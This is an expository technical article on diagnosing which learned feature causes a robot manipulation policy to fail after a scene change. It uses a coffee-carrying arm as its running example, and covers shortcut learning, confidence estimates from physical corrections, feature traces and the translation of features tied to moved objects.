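# Identifying which learned feature causes a robot manipulation policy to fail after the scene changes

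## Why a failure does not reveal its cause

A robot manipulation policy is a learned mapping from what a robot observes (camera images, joint positions and often an instruction in words) to the movements it makes. Such policies can fold clothes and assemble objects, but they fail easily. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists differences in an object's shape, position or appearance, in the lighting, and in the wording of an instruction among the changes that can disrupt current policies. Diagnosing such a failure means finding out what the policy was relying on when the change occurred.

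A robot arm learns to carry cups of coffee across a table from human demonstrations. In every demonstration, a laptop lies at the left end of the table with a vase beside it, and the person steers the cup around to the right. The arm learns this detour. Someone then moves the laptop to the right end but leaves the vase where it was, and the arm carries the coffee over the keyboard. This example is slightly altered from *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), where the vase stands on top of the laptop and the question is whether what the robot learned should move with the laptop or stay with the vase.

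An observer sees only that the coffee passes over a laptop, and many explanations fit that. The arm may have learned to avoid the vase, or to avoid the left end of the table regardless of what stands there. The network may fail to recognize a laptop in an unfamiliar spot, or it may locate the laptop correctly and still take the old route. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found roughly this second problem in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, where a model reaches for where an object used to be. The laptop's move may even be irrelevant, since robots often fail in familiar set-ups because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small control errors accumulate (*EqC*, 2026).

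### How the arm learned the detour

Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, usually by guiding the robot or operating it remotely. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the person's action at each recorded moment from what the robot observed. The training score measures how closely the network's actions match the person's, and does not account for the person's reasons.

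Other robots learn a reward function, a rule that scores how good a situation or movement is. Papers on robot motion often write it as a cost, which is the same thing with the sign flipped. In inverse reinforcement learning the robot infers the cost from demonstrations and then plans the movement that costs least. Lourenço and colleagues write the cost of a state x as

C(x) = θᵀφ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of reward features, numbers computed from the state (how near the cup is to the laptop, say), and θ is a list of weights for how much each one matters. Their simulated arm had two features, one for the laptop and one for the vase. But each feature took the positions of both objects as input, so nothing in the robot recorded which feature belonged to which object. A tidy list of features does not by itself settle the question about the vase.

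Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a policy met in training and those it meets in use. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) divides it into state shift and reward shift. In a state shift, the scene changes, as when the laptop moves. In a reward shift, the person's wishes differ from the ones the policy trained on. For example, if the laptop had stayed in place but its owner wanted the arm to keep farther away from it than the demonstrators did, the arm would have failed to meet her wishes even though it did exactly what it had learned.

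### What a diagnosis can name

The question "Why did the coffee go over the laptop?" has four kinds of answer in this literature, and all four can be true of the same failure.

The cause of a failure may be a scene factor, a property of the scene that can change, here the laptop's position. Peng and colleagues look for causes of this kind. In their example, a household robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes into the coffee table when it goes to fetch a glass mug. The owner has no easy way to tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's location caused the crash.

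The cause may be a reward feature. The feature value that should have risen near the laptop may have risen near the vase instead, or the robot may have had no laptop feature at all. Lourenço and colleagues insist on distinguishing these two cases. A robot that learns a new feature after every misunderstanding keeps adding features, and new false correlations with them.

A network trained by behavioural cloning has activations, the numbers its layers pass along. An internal feature is a direction in those activations that responds to a particular thing or decision. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe a gripper that closes short of a bowl in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started to close too early. If the feature for closing is active while the one for being near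 the bowl is not, they diagnose an early closure.

The cause may also be a set of training demonstrations. *CUPID* (Agia et al., 2025) estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the policy's success when the robot runs on its own. In the coffee case, the vase was beside the laptop in every demonstration, so all of them are suspect.

Most of the methods in the coming sections are designed to find only one of these answers, so ranking them by accuracy makes little sense. Someone can know that the laptop's position mattered without knowing which part of the network failed to follow it, or find an internal feature that stayed off without knowing which recordings produced that feature.

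### Shortcuts

The suspicion about the vase has a formal version. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, split an observation into a causal part u, which determines the right action, and a coincidental part v, which merely accompanied u in training. For the coffee arm, u is where the laptop is and v is where the vase is. A sound policy satisfies

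P(a|u,v) = P(a|u)

The equation means that once the laptop's position is fixed, moving the vase does not change the probability of any action a. A policy that violates the equation has learned a shortcut. But satisfying it does not guarantee good behaviour, because an arm that ignores both objects and always takes the same route also satisfies it.

The table below sets three policies side by side. Each of them steers the cup to one side of the table.

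| Scene | Policy that avoids the laptop | Policy that avoids the vase | Policy that always avoids the left end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: laptop left, vase left | passes right | passes right | passes right |
| The failure: laptop right, vase left | passes left | passes right, over the laptop | passes right, over the laptop |
| Vase moved too: laptop right, vase right | passes left | passes left | passes right, over the laptop |

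The three policies behave identically in the training scene, so they fit the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations of the same scene would not help distinguish them. Moving the laptop rules out a policy that avoids the laptop and recognises it reliably. It does not distinguish avoiding the vase from avoiding the left end, because the vase is still at the left end. Telling those two apart requires moving the vase as well.

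Testing the policy on held-back demonstrations does not solve this problem, because those recordings contain the same coincidence. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input includes the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other network's input has the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly on the road.

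In driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, one policy received the car's past positions and another did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations better while relying more on features that did not cause the demonstrated actions.

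The number of possible explanations doubles with each separate factor in an observation. If each of n factors may or may not influence the action, de Haan and colleagues count 2ⁿ possible causal structures, or 1,024 for ten factors. They propose choosing among these by intervening, for example by setting the brake light on or off and seeing whether the expert driver brakes. They want to know what caused the expert's actions so that they can train a better policy. Engineers diagnosing a failure need to know what caused the policy's actions, which is easier to test in one respect because they can run a policy on altered inputs as often as they like.

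The feature that causes a failure may also differ between two policies with the same training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in several applications of machine learning outside robotics, models that performed equally well on familiar data behaved differently under stress tests, even though they differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. If this carries over to robots, a diagnosis of one trained network may not apply to another trained on the same coffee recordings.

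Tong and colleagues measure the strength of a shortcut by the conditional mutual information I(a;v|u), the amount that v adds to a prediction of the action once u is known. It follows from the table that when the laptop's position fully determines the vase's, v adds nothing, so the measure is zero even for a policy that responds only to the vase. The measure is informative only on scenes where the laptop's position does not fully determine the vase's.

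How do such coincidences get into large datasets? Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, blame the way in which researchers assemble them, from many smaller collections that each come from one laboratory with its own camera angles and tasks. For two collections that share no values of u or v, and within which u and v vary independently, they derive a normalised correlation of

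4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of u and v inside both collections. If each collection has one laptop position and one vase position, C is 0 and the correlation is a perfect 1. With four equally likely positions for each object in each collection, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third.

In one experiment, researchers used a physical arm controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model (a policy built on a pretrained model that handles images and text). They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations that paired one camera viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with another. When they swapped the pairing, the arm tended to ignore the instruction and do the task paired with that viewpoint in training. Its success rate was 0.2, and its shortcut score, a measure of how far it did the wrong task, was 0.6. After they added demonstrations with a third object,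 filmed from both viewpoints, the shortcut score dropped to 0 and the success rate rose to 0.75.

This is good evidence that viewpoint was the cue, because the experimenters created the correlation themselves and knew what to check. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the specific correlations that policies exploit after training on the large public datasets. Anyone who has bought a robot and wants to know why it moved over the laptop is in the same position.

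### Detection, diagnosis and repair

People often use "diagnosis" for three different jobs. One is detection, which determines only whether the robot is failing. Agia defines a failure detector as a function that takes everything the robot has observed and done so far and returns either "ok" or "failure". His detector, Sentinel, catches over 97% of failures of types nobody had specified in advance, across simulated and real tasks. But he writes that monitoring "does not explain why a policy behaves as it does".

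Detecting a failure also differs from detecting a shift. *EqC* labels episodes by their outcome alone, because a capable policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and an alarm would then call in a person unnecessarily. An alarm that went off whenever the laptop moved would detect the shift but might be wrong about whether the coffee task would fail.

*ProTracer* (2026) defines diagnosis as deciding after the event whether the episode failed, then giving the type of failure, an explanation, a suggestion for avoiding it and the moment of onset. Onset is the earliest deviation from which the robot never recovers, so a fumbled grasp followed by a successful retry does not count. A full report on the coffee arm could meet this definition (wrong path, cup over laptop, from the fourth second on) without mentioning the vase. A stronger diagnosis, which is harder to make, names what the policy relied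 on.

Repair changes the robot so that it stops failing, and it can succeed without a diagnosis. Fresh demonstrations with the laptop and the vase in many different arrangements would probably fix the arm whichever shortcut it had learned. Someone has to spend time giving those demonstrations, and Peng and colleagues want a diagnosis mainly to reduce that time. In their method, the person demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed. The system then searches for the smallest edit to that scene that brings the policy's actions close to the demonstration. The person says whether the property it has found should matter for the task. After that, the system retrains the policy on the demonstration and on copies of it in which it has varied whatever should not matter. Ahmed and colleagues offer no method of repair.

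A repair can also look successful but address the wrong cause. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags the arm away from a laptop. The drag also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. A robot can fit that correction perfectly by learning to keep a certain distance from the edge, and the error will appear the next time the laptop moves.

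### A test for a named cause

Any claim to have found a cause can be tested by changing only that cause and checking whether the behaviour changes. For a scene factor, this means moving the vase and running the policy again. For a reward feature, it means altering the feature or its weight and letting the robot replan. For an internal feature, it means holding the activation at a chosen value while the arm moves. For a set of demonstrations, it means retraining without them, or at least estimating the effect of doing so. A high confidence score for a diagnosis does not replace these tests.

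Requiring that a change to a feature also change the robot's behavior rules out features that merely accompany failure. For example, a feature may become active before every spill but have no influence on the arm.

Changing nothing else is the harder part. The push on the arm changes four things at once, so Ngui and colleagues hold the robot's motion fixed and have the person move objects instead. An edit can then only concern the object that moved. Even so, this controls only for the things somebody thought to hold constant. Moving a laptop, for example, also moves its shadow and changes which part of the table it hides from the camera.

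Even a clear result does not always identify a single cause. Peng and colleagues note that more than one change to a scene may restore the right behaviour, so they have a person check the candidate. A test can also miss a real cause when two cues can each produce the same behaviour. Suppose the arm avoids both the left end of the table and the vase, and either tendency alone is enough to send it right. Removing the vase then changes nothing, and a tester who stops there will wrongly conclude that the policy does not respond to it.

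## Detecting that no known feature explains a correction

The arm carrying the coffee starts to move over the laptop, and its owner pushes it aside. Most controllers treat such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for arms that people touch, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that the push is also information. A person who intervenes probably thinks the path is wrong, in which case the cost function that produced it is wrong too.

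To learn from a push, the robot works out which of the reward features on its list it weighted wrongly. This goes badly when the push concerns something that is not on the list.

### How a push changes the weights

The cost of a whole path ξ is

C(ξ) = θᵀΦ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) adds up each reward feature over all the states along the path. The robot plans the path ξ_R that costs least under its current weights θ. A push happens at one moment, so the robot has to guess which whole path the person would have preferred. It bends its plan:

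ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

Here U_H holds the push u_H (the torques her hand produces at the joints) at the moment of contact and zeros at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over neighbouring points, so the path curves smoothly instead of jumping at a single point, and μ sets how far it bends. The start and end of the path stay fixed.

The robot then compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights:

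θ ← θ − α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive this rule from two assumptions: the bent path is better than the planned one, and the right weights are probably not far from the current ones. In terms of cost, the robot looks for the θ that minimises

θᵀ(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) + ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

The feature difference pulls θ towards weights that make the bent path cheaper than the planned one, and the squared distance penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule, with α controlling how far one push can move the weights. (Losey and colleagues work with rewards instead of costs, so their version has a plus sign.)

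Suppose the coffee arm has one feature for closeness to the laptop and another for height above the table, and the owner's push moves the arm sideways and slightly down. Closeness to the laptop, summed along the path, falls from 10 to 4, and height falls from 12 to 9. With α = 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.6 and the weight on height by 0.3. The arm's new path stays away from the laptop, as she wanted, but is also lower, which she didn't ask for.

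A correction affects more than the part of the path where the person pushed the arm, because the robot changes its weights and then replans. In one illustration by Losey and colleagues, a person pushes a robot away from an obstacle, and the new path also keeps farther from a second obstacle that the robot has not reached yet. An unintended change to the weights can likewise alter later parts of the path.

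### One feature at a time

People find it hard to push a seven-joint arm so that exactly one feature changes. Bajcsy and three co-authors therefore proposed in 2018 that the robot should pick out the one feature the person meant to change and leave the other weights alone. In a user study, they compared this with updating all the weights at once. According to the abstract in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the results suggest that people teach better one feature at a time, especially in tasks where several features need changing. The restriction applies to each moment of contact, not to the whole task. A person can fix the height with one push and the cup's angle with the next, and the second push is less likely to undo the first.

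To choose the feature, Losey and colleagues calculate how the features of the best path would change if the robot altered only the i-th weight. They call this vector J_i, and the robot picks the i for which

|J_i · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))|

is largest. Calculating J_i takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so they assume that altering a weight mainly alters its own feature. The rule then simply picks the feature that changed most. In the example above the robot would raise the weight on closeness to the laptop by 0.6 and leave height alone.

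The shortcut seems doubtful when features change together. If a vase stands beside the laptop, putting more weight on avoiding either one moves the arm away from both, so the feature that changed most may not be the one the person had in mind. More fundamentally, the rule always selects a feature, even when none explains the correction. If the coffee arm has no laptop feature and receives the same push, height is the only feature left. It has changed by 3, so the rule attributes the push to a preference for carrying the coffee lower.

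### Comparing the push with the easiest alternative

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot to keep it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people. The push happens to change the robot's distance to the table, so it learns to move closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty over the weights does not prevent this, because the robot compares possible weights without checking whether any of them are right.

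Their remedy uses the effort in the push. If the woman had wanted the arm nearer the table, she would have pushed it down, because a mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower an arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations and named the resulting measure situational confidence.

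The calculation starts from a model of a noisily rational person, someone who tends to choose good pushes but makes mistakes. The probability of a push is proportional to

exp(−β(θᵀΦ(ξ_H) + λ‖u_H‖²))

so a push is likelier when it gives a cheap path and takes little effort, with λ setting how much effort counts. The number β controls how consistently the person does this. At β = 0 she pushes at random, and as β grows towards infinity she always chooses the best push. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push, and they read a low value as a sign that the robot's features cannot account for what she did.

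Estimating β and θ together would be too slow on a moving arm. To separate them, they assume that the person first decides which feature values she wants and then looks for an easy push that produces them. The robot already has the feature values of the bent path, so it can search for the smallest push u* that would have led to the same ones:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to Φ(ξ_R + μA⁻¹U) = Φ(ξ_H)

Here U holds the candidate push u in the way that U_H holds the real one. Every push that meets the condition gives the same feature values, so the term θᵀΦ is equal for all of them and cancels. The robot can therefore calculate its confidence before it has settled on any weights. After an approximation to the remaining integral, the log-probability of the actual push is, apart from a constant,

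(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where k is the number of dimensions in a push, seven for an arm with seven joints. The value of β that makes this largest is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The denominator measures wasted effort, which is the person's effort minus the least effort that would have produced the same feature change. It is never negative, because u* is the smallest push that produces that change.

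In this example, k = 7, λ = 1 and the owner's push has ‖u_H‖² = 10. If she pushes the arm almost straight down and the robot has a height feature, the smallest equivalent push, u*, might have a squared size of 9. The waste is then 1 and β̂ is 3.5. If she pushes mostly sideways, a downward push with a squared size of 1 might change the height just as much, so the waste is 9 and β̂ is about 0.39. If her push changes no known feature, u* is zero. All of her effort is then unexplained, so the waste is 10 and β̂ is 0.35, the lowest value a push of this size can give.

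People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues run the calculation for each feature separately. A push can then count as an efficient way to change the cup's angle but an inefficient way to change its height.

The robot still has to decide how much to learn from a given β̂. For this, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to the explained pushes (E = 1) and another to the unexplained pushes (E = 0). When a new push arrives, the robot uses these curves to calculate the probability that its features explain it, and multiplies the learning step by a fraction:

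θ ← θ − α · Γ₁/(Γ₁ + Γ₀) · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Γ₁ is the probability of E = 1 given β̂, multiplied by the probability of the observed feature values if E = 1. Γ₀ is the same product for E = 0, where the model treats the feature values as random noise around those of the planned path. The fraction is 1 if the robot assigns probability 1 to its features explaining the push, which gives the ordinary update rule, and 0 if it assigns probability 0, which leaves the weights unchanged.

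### Tests with demonstrations

To test the extension to complete demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a seven-joint JACO arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to a point just above a table. The robot's three features were the speed of the motion, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. The robot calculated the probability of each combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, given the demonstrations.

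| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high confidence for 10 of the 12 people | Correct weights, lower confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No weights stand out, lowest confidence | The same, more strongly |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, from another starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" for some paths, lowest confidence for others | Low confidence, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
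| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Correct weights, fairly high confidence |

The laptop and body tasks in the top two rows came out as hoped, though pooling the demonstrations lowered the confidence in the laptop task. The peak moved from β = 100 for one good demonstration to about 1 for all twelve, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop.

Changing the starting position sometimes made the robot confident for the wrong reason. From the new position, some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot explained them very well with its laptop feature, although nobody was thinking about the laptop. High confidence therefore means only that some known feature fits what the person did, and that fit can be a coincidence, much as the vase fitted the original coffee demonstrations. The coincidence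 became clear because other people took the shortest path around their own body and ignored the laptop, and the laptop feature could not explain those paths.

The table task produced the opposite error. The robot scored a path by adding up its distance from the table at every point, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to table height immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations scored as careless even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish a faulty set of features from a faulty model of how people behave.

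### Tests with pushes

For corrections, they recruited 12 other people and asked each to change one thing about the arm's motion: its distance to the table, its distance to the person or the angle of the cup. Each person pushed once per run while the arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. The researchers then calculated β̂ several times, each time assuming the robot had a different subset of the features. The same push could therefore count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another, so a difference in β̂ between the two could not come from people pushing more skilfully for some features than for others.

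Confidence was significantly higher on average for pushes that the robot's known features could explain than for pushes they could not (p = 0.0017). It was near zero for most unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, because some people pushed more efficiently than others. Unexplained pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as valid would have learned something false from them.

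In a further experiment, the robot did learn from corrections as it received them. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds and none with experience of this robot, corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half the tasks. Each person used two versions, one that always applied the full update and one that scaled the update by its confidence, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed everyone the wrong and right paths beforehand so they would all teach the same thing.

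The main measure was regret, the difference in feature values between the path the robot took and the ideal path. When the robot lacked the feature, scaling by confidence significantly reduced both regret (p = 0.001) and the total change in the weights (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither regret (p = 0.9991) nor the total change in the weights (p = 0.1584) differed significantly between the methods. With 12 participants, this does not establish that the methods are equally good.

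In questionnaires, people reported less unintended learning with the confidence-based version (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This fits the design, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but doesn't help it work out what the correction meant. If the coffee arm had no laptop feature, it would ignore the push and keep moving over the keyboard, and its owner would have to push it again.

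Bobu and colleagues had already reported both push experiments, with the same figures, in 2018, so the two publications are one body of evidence rather than a result and a replication.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot with low confidence could stop and ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) worked out what it should ask for. Demonstrations of the whole task, the usual request, show the missing feature only indirectly, mixed with everything else the person cares about. A neural network can use these demonstrations to learn a reward directly from the raw positions of the arm and the objects, but that reward may fail in places far from the demonstrations.

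When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot pauses learning from the push and asks the person for a new kind of input, called a feature trace. To give one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, she starts with the arm directly above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

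A trace contains no measured values, only an order. Each position should score at least as high on the new feature as every later one, so a trace of 21 positions yields 210 comparisons. A small neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs. The model allows for unsteady hands by treating each comparison as a probability:

P(s scores higher than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Comparisons within one trace do not put different traces on a common scale. The method therefore adds pairs that should tie: the start of each trace with the start of every other, and likewise for the ends. The network minimises

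L = −Σ log [e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))] − ½ Σ log [e^(φ(s)+φ(s′)) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))²]

The left-hand sum is over the ordered pairs and shrinks as earlier positions score higher than later ones. The right-hand sum is over the ties and is smallest when the two scores in each tie are equal.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it could not explain. It updates the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after this training is the new one, and replans. Based on experiments with a physical seven-joint arm and a user study in simulation, Bobu and colleagues report that the learned rewards generalised better than those from the demonstration-based method and needed less human input. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that start with no reward, where a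 person teaches the features one by one and then teaches the robot how to combine them.

The new feature can also pick up spurious correlations. The raw scene description had 27 position values, for the arm's joints and the objects, along with the gripper's orientation. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because of spurious correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues trained each feature on only one or the other. They also treated a moving laptop as a harder problem than a stationary one, collecting 40 traces for a feature they would test with the laptop in a new position and 20 for the ordinary laptop feature.

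The method also leaves much of the diagnosis to the person. The robot detects only that its existing features do not fit the correction. Bobu and colleagues reason that the person knows what she was correcting, so she can choose the right traces.

### Why low confidence does not name the feature

Suppose the coffee arm learned a laptop feature, but only from demonstrations in which the laptop was at the left end of the table. The feature's value rises near the left end and stays flat elsewhere. The laptop is now at the right end, and the owner pushes the arm away from it. The push hardly changes the feature's value, and a tiny push would have changed it just as much, so β̂ is low. An arm that never learned a laptop feature can also produce a low β̂.

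Traces are the right repair only for an arm that lacks the feature. Lourenço and colleagues point out that earlier work did not distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy push. It either took low confidence as a sign of a clumsy push and learned less from that push, or took it as a sign of a missing feature and asked for more data.

Perception errors could also lower a robot's confidence. Bobu and colleagues gave their robot the true positions of the objects and the person, so such errors could not have affected their results. If a robot located the laptop by camera, an error in the laptop's position might make a sensible push look wasteful.

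A single low value of β̂ could result from any of these causes. To distinguish an outdated feature from a missing one, Lourenço and colleagues shift the existing features to follow the moved object, then recalculate the confidence.

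## Finding the feature tied to the object that moved

An outdated laptop feature still has its high values where the laptop was during the demonstrations. Even if the owner taught the coffee arm about laptops again, the old feature would keep making the arm avoid that spot, which is now empty.

Lourenço and colleagues say that a feature tied to the object that moved does not generalise, and their method tries to recognise it before the robot requests a new feature.

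*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) shows how an unneeded feature can harm a robot's behavior. A user who wrongly believes that a bowl matters tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for closeness to the bowl. Later, when the robot has to stay away from a laptop, the bowl feature pulls its path off course until the user tells it to ignore the bowl.

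### Moving the path back to the training place

The method tests whether the push would have made sense if the laptop had never moved. The robot can check this because it learned feature values for the area around where the laptop was during training.

It starts by calculating how far each object i has moved:

Δᵢ = oᵢ − õᵢ

where oᵢ is the old position and õᵢ the new one. If the laptop has moved one metre to the right, its Δ points one metre to the left. The robot doesn't yet know which features should follow the laptop, so it plans a path with the features as they are and waits for a correction. A push with high β̂ changes only the weights, and a push with low β̂ starts the diagnosis.

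The robot then takes the planned path ξ_R and the bent path ξ_H and slides both by Δ. They now run past the laptop's training place exactly as the real paths run past the laptop. For each feature, the robot looks for the smallest push that would have produced the same change there:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to Φ(ξ_R + Δ + μA⁻¹U) = Φ(ξ_H + Δ)

If u*_Δ is the solution, the shifted confidence is

β̂_Δ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*_Δ‖²))

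This is the earlier formula for β̂ with a different smallest push. The condition is written with Φ, the full list of features, but both the algorithm and the experiment go through the features one at a time.

A high β̂_Δ means that the feature would explain the push well if the laptop were still in its training place. Lourenço and colleagues conclude that the feature depends on the laptop, and they translate it. In terms of the position p of the robot's hand, the translation amounts to

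φ̃(p) = φ(p + Δ)

so the feature takes the values around the new laptop that it used to take around the old one. Because the trained feature also depends on the arm's joints, the robot has to find joint angles that put its hand at p + Δ while its base stays where it is. Near the limit of the arm's reach, there may be no such angles.

The robot uses a single push both to locate the feature and to adjust its weight. After translating the feature, it uses the translated version to recalculate the ordinary β̂ for that push, then updates the weights and replans.

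| Ordinary β̂ | Shifted β̂_Δ | Conclusion | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not needed | The features still fit the scene | Changes the weights |
| Low | High for at least one feature | That feature should follow the moved object | Translates it, then changes the weights |
| Low | Low for every feature | A feature is missing | Asks the person to teach one |

### One simulated scene

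Lourenço and colleagues tried this on a simulated seven-joint JACO arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. A black rectangle represented the laptop and a white cube represented the vase. The robot had two features, distance-to-laptop and distance-to-vase. Despite their names, both have high values near the object and low values far from it. In training, the laptop feature covered a large area in the centre of the table, and the vase feature covered a smaller area in the bottom left corner. A person corrected the arm by applying torques with a mouse cursor.

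When the person pushes the arm away from the vase, which hasn't moved, the vase feature explains the push and the robot only changes a weight.

Then the laptop moves, the arm passes close to its new position, and the person pushes the arm away again. These are the sums of the two features along each path:

| Path | Laptop feature | Vase feature |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path, where it really ran | 0 | 0 |
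| Path bent by the push, where it really ran | 0 | 0 |
| Planned path, shifted to the training place | 20.13 | 0 |
| Bent path, shifted to the training place | 18.6 | 0 |

Neither feature changed where the paths actually ran, so the robot could not explain the push. At the training location, the push lowers the laptop feature by 1.53, or about 8%. The vase feature stays at zero, so the smallest push that accounts for its lack of change is no push, and its β̂_Δ is small. For the laptop feature, Lourenço and colleagues report that the smallest push equals the one the person gave. Its β̂_Δ is large, and the robot translates the feature to the new position.

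This is a single illustrative scenario. It includes no success rates, comparison with another method or user study, and it gives the confidences only as "small" and "large". It shows that the calculation can work, but not how often.

The scene is also easy. If the smallest push exactly equals the real push, the denominator of β̂_Δ is zero and the confidence is infinite. People's pushes in the experiments by Bobu and colleagues were not this efficient, and the confidence estimated from them varied widely even when the robot had the right feature. The vase feature is zero on all four paths, so it could not have competed with the laptop feature. The scene also does not raise the motivating question of the vase on top of the laptop, because the two objects start well apart and each has its own feature.

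### The calculation with simple numbers

The following example is invented and does not come from Lourenço and colleagues. In it, the table is flat, distances are in metres, and the push is the displacement of one point on the arm's path instead of the whole path.

The laptop's training place is (0, 0), and the robot has learned the feature

φ(p) = max(0, 1 − d/0.5)

where d is the distance from the hand to (0, 0). The feature is 1 directly over the training place, falls steadily with distance and is 0 from half a metre outwards. Somebody moves the laptop to (1, 0), so Δ = (−1, 0). The arm is about to pass through (1, 0.1), only ten centimetres from the laptop's centre, and the owner pushes it to (1, 0.3).

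Both points are at least a metre from (0, 0), so the feature is zero before and after the push. The smallest push consistent with an unchanged feature is zero, so the feature explains nothing.

After the shift, the owner pushes the hand from (0, 0.1) to (0, 0.3), and the feature falls from 0.8 to 0.4. For the feature to reach 0.4, the hand has to end up 0.3 from the training place. It starts 0.1 away, so the shortest push is 0.2 straight outwards, which is exactly what the owner did. Her push and u*_Δ both have a squared size of 0.04, so the feature explains the whole push.

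Suppose she had pushed partly sideways, to (1.2, 0.3). The shifted push then ends at (0.2, 0.3), about 0.361 from the training place. The shortest push that reaches that distance has a length of 0.261 and a squared length of 0.068, while her push has a squared length of 0.08. The feature explains 0.068/0.08, or about 85%, of the push, and the sideways part accounts for the rest.

The explained share is easier to compare between pushes than β̂_Δ, which also depends on how hard the person pushed. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂_Δ is about 83 for the second push and 400 for a five-centimetre push that the feature does not explain at all.

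### A vase feature that never reaches zero

The example can also include a vase at (−1, −1) that hasn't moved. If the vase's feature has the same shape as the laptop's, it is zero everywhere near these paths and explains no part of either push. This matches the simulated scene, where the vase sums were all zero.

But suppose the vase feature is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that gets very small far from the vase but never reaches zero. Then any push that changes the hand's distance from the vase also changes the feature. The first push, shifted by the laptop's Δ, takes the hand from 1.487 to 1.640 metres from the vase. The smallest push that changes the feature by the same amount is the difference between those distances, 0.154 metres, and its square is about 59% of the square of the real push. So the vase feature appears to account for more than half of a push that was about the laptop,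 even though the vase is almost a metre and a half from the shifted path.

The diagonal push comes out worse:

| Push | Laptop feature, before the shift | Laptop feature, after the shift | Gaussian vase feature, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| To (1, 0.3) | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| To (1.2, 0.3) | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

The diagonal push happens to point almost directly away from where the vase would be relative to the shifted path, so the vase feature fits the push better than the laptop feature does. With a threshold of 80%, the algorithm would translate both features, and the arm would no longer avoid the actual vase. Even without a shift, the Gaussian vase feature explains 93% of the diagonal push. If the robot counts that as high confidence, it never starts the diagnosis and just learns to keep farther from the vase.

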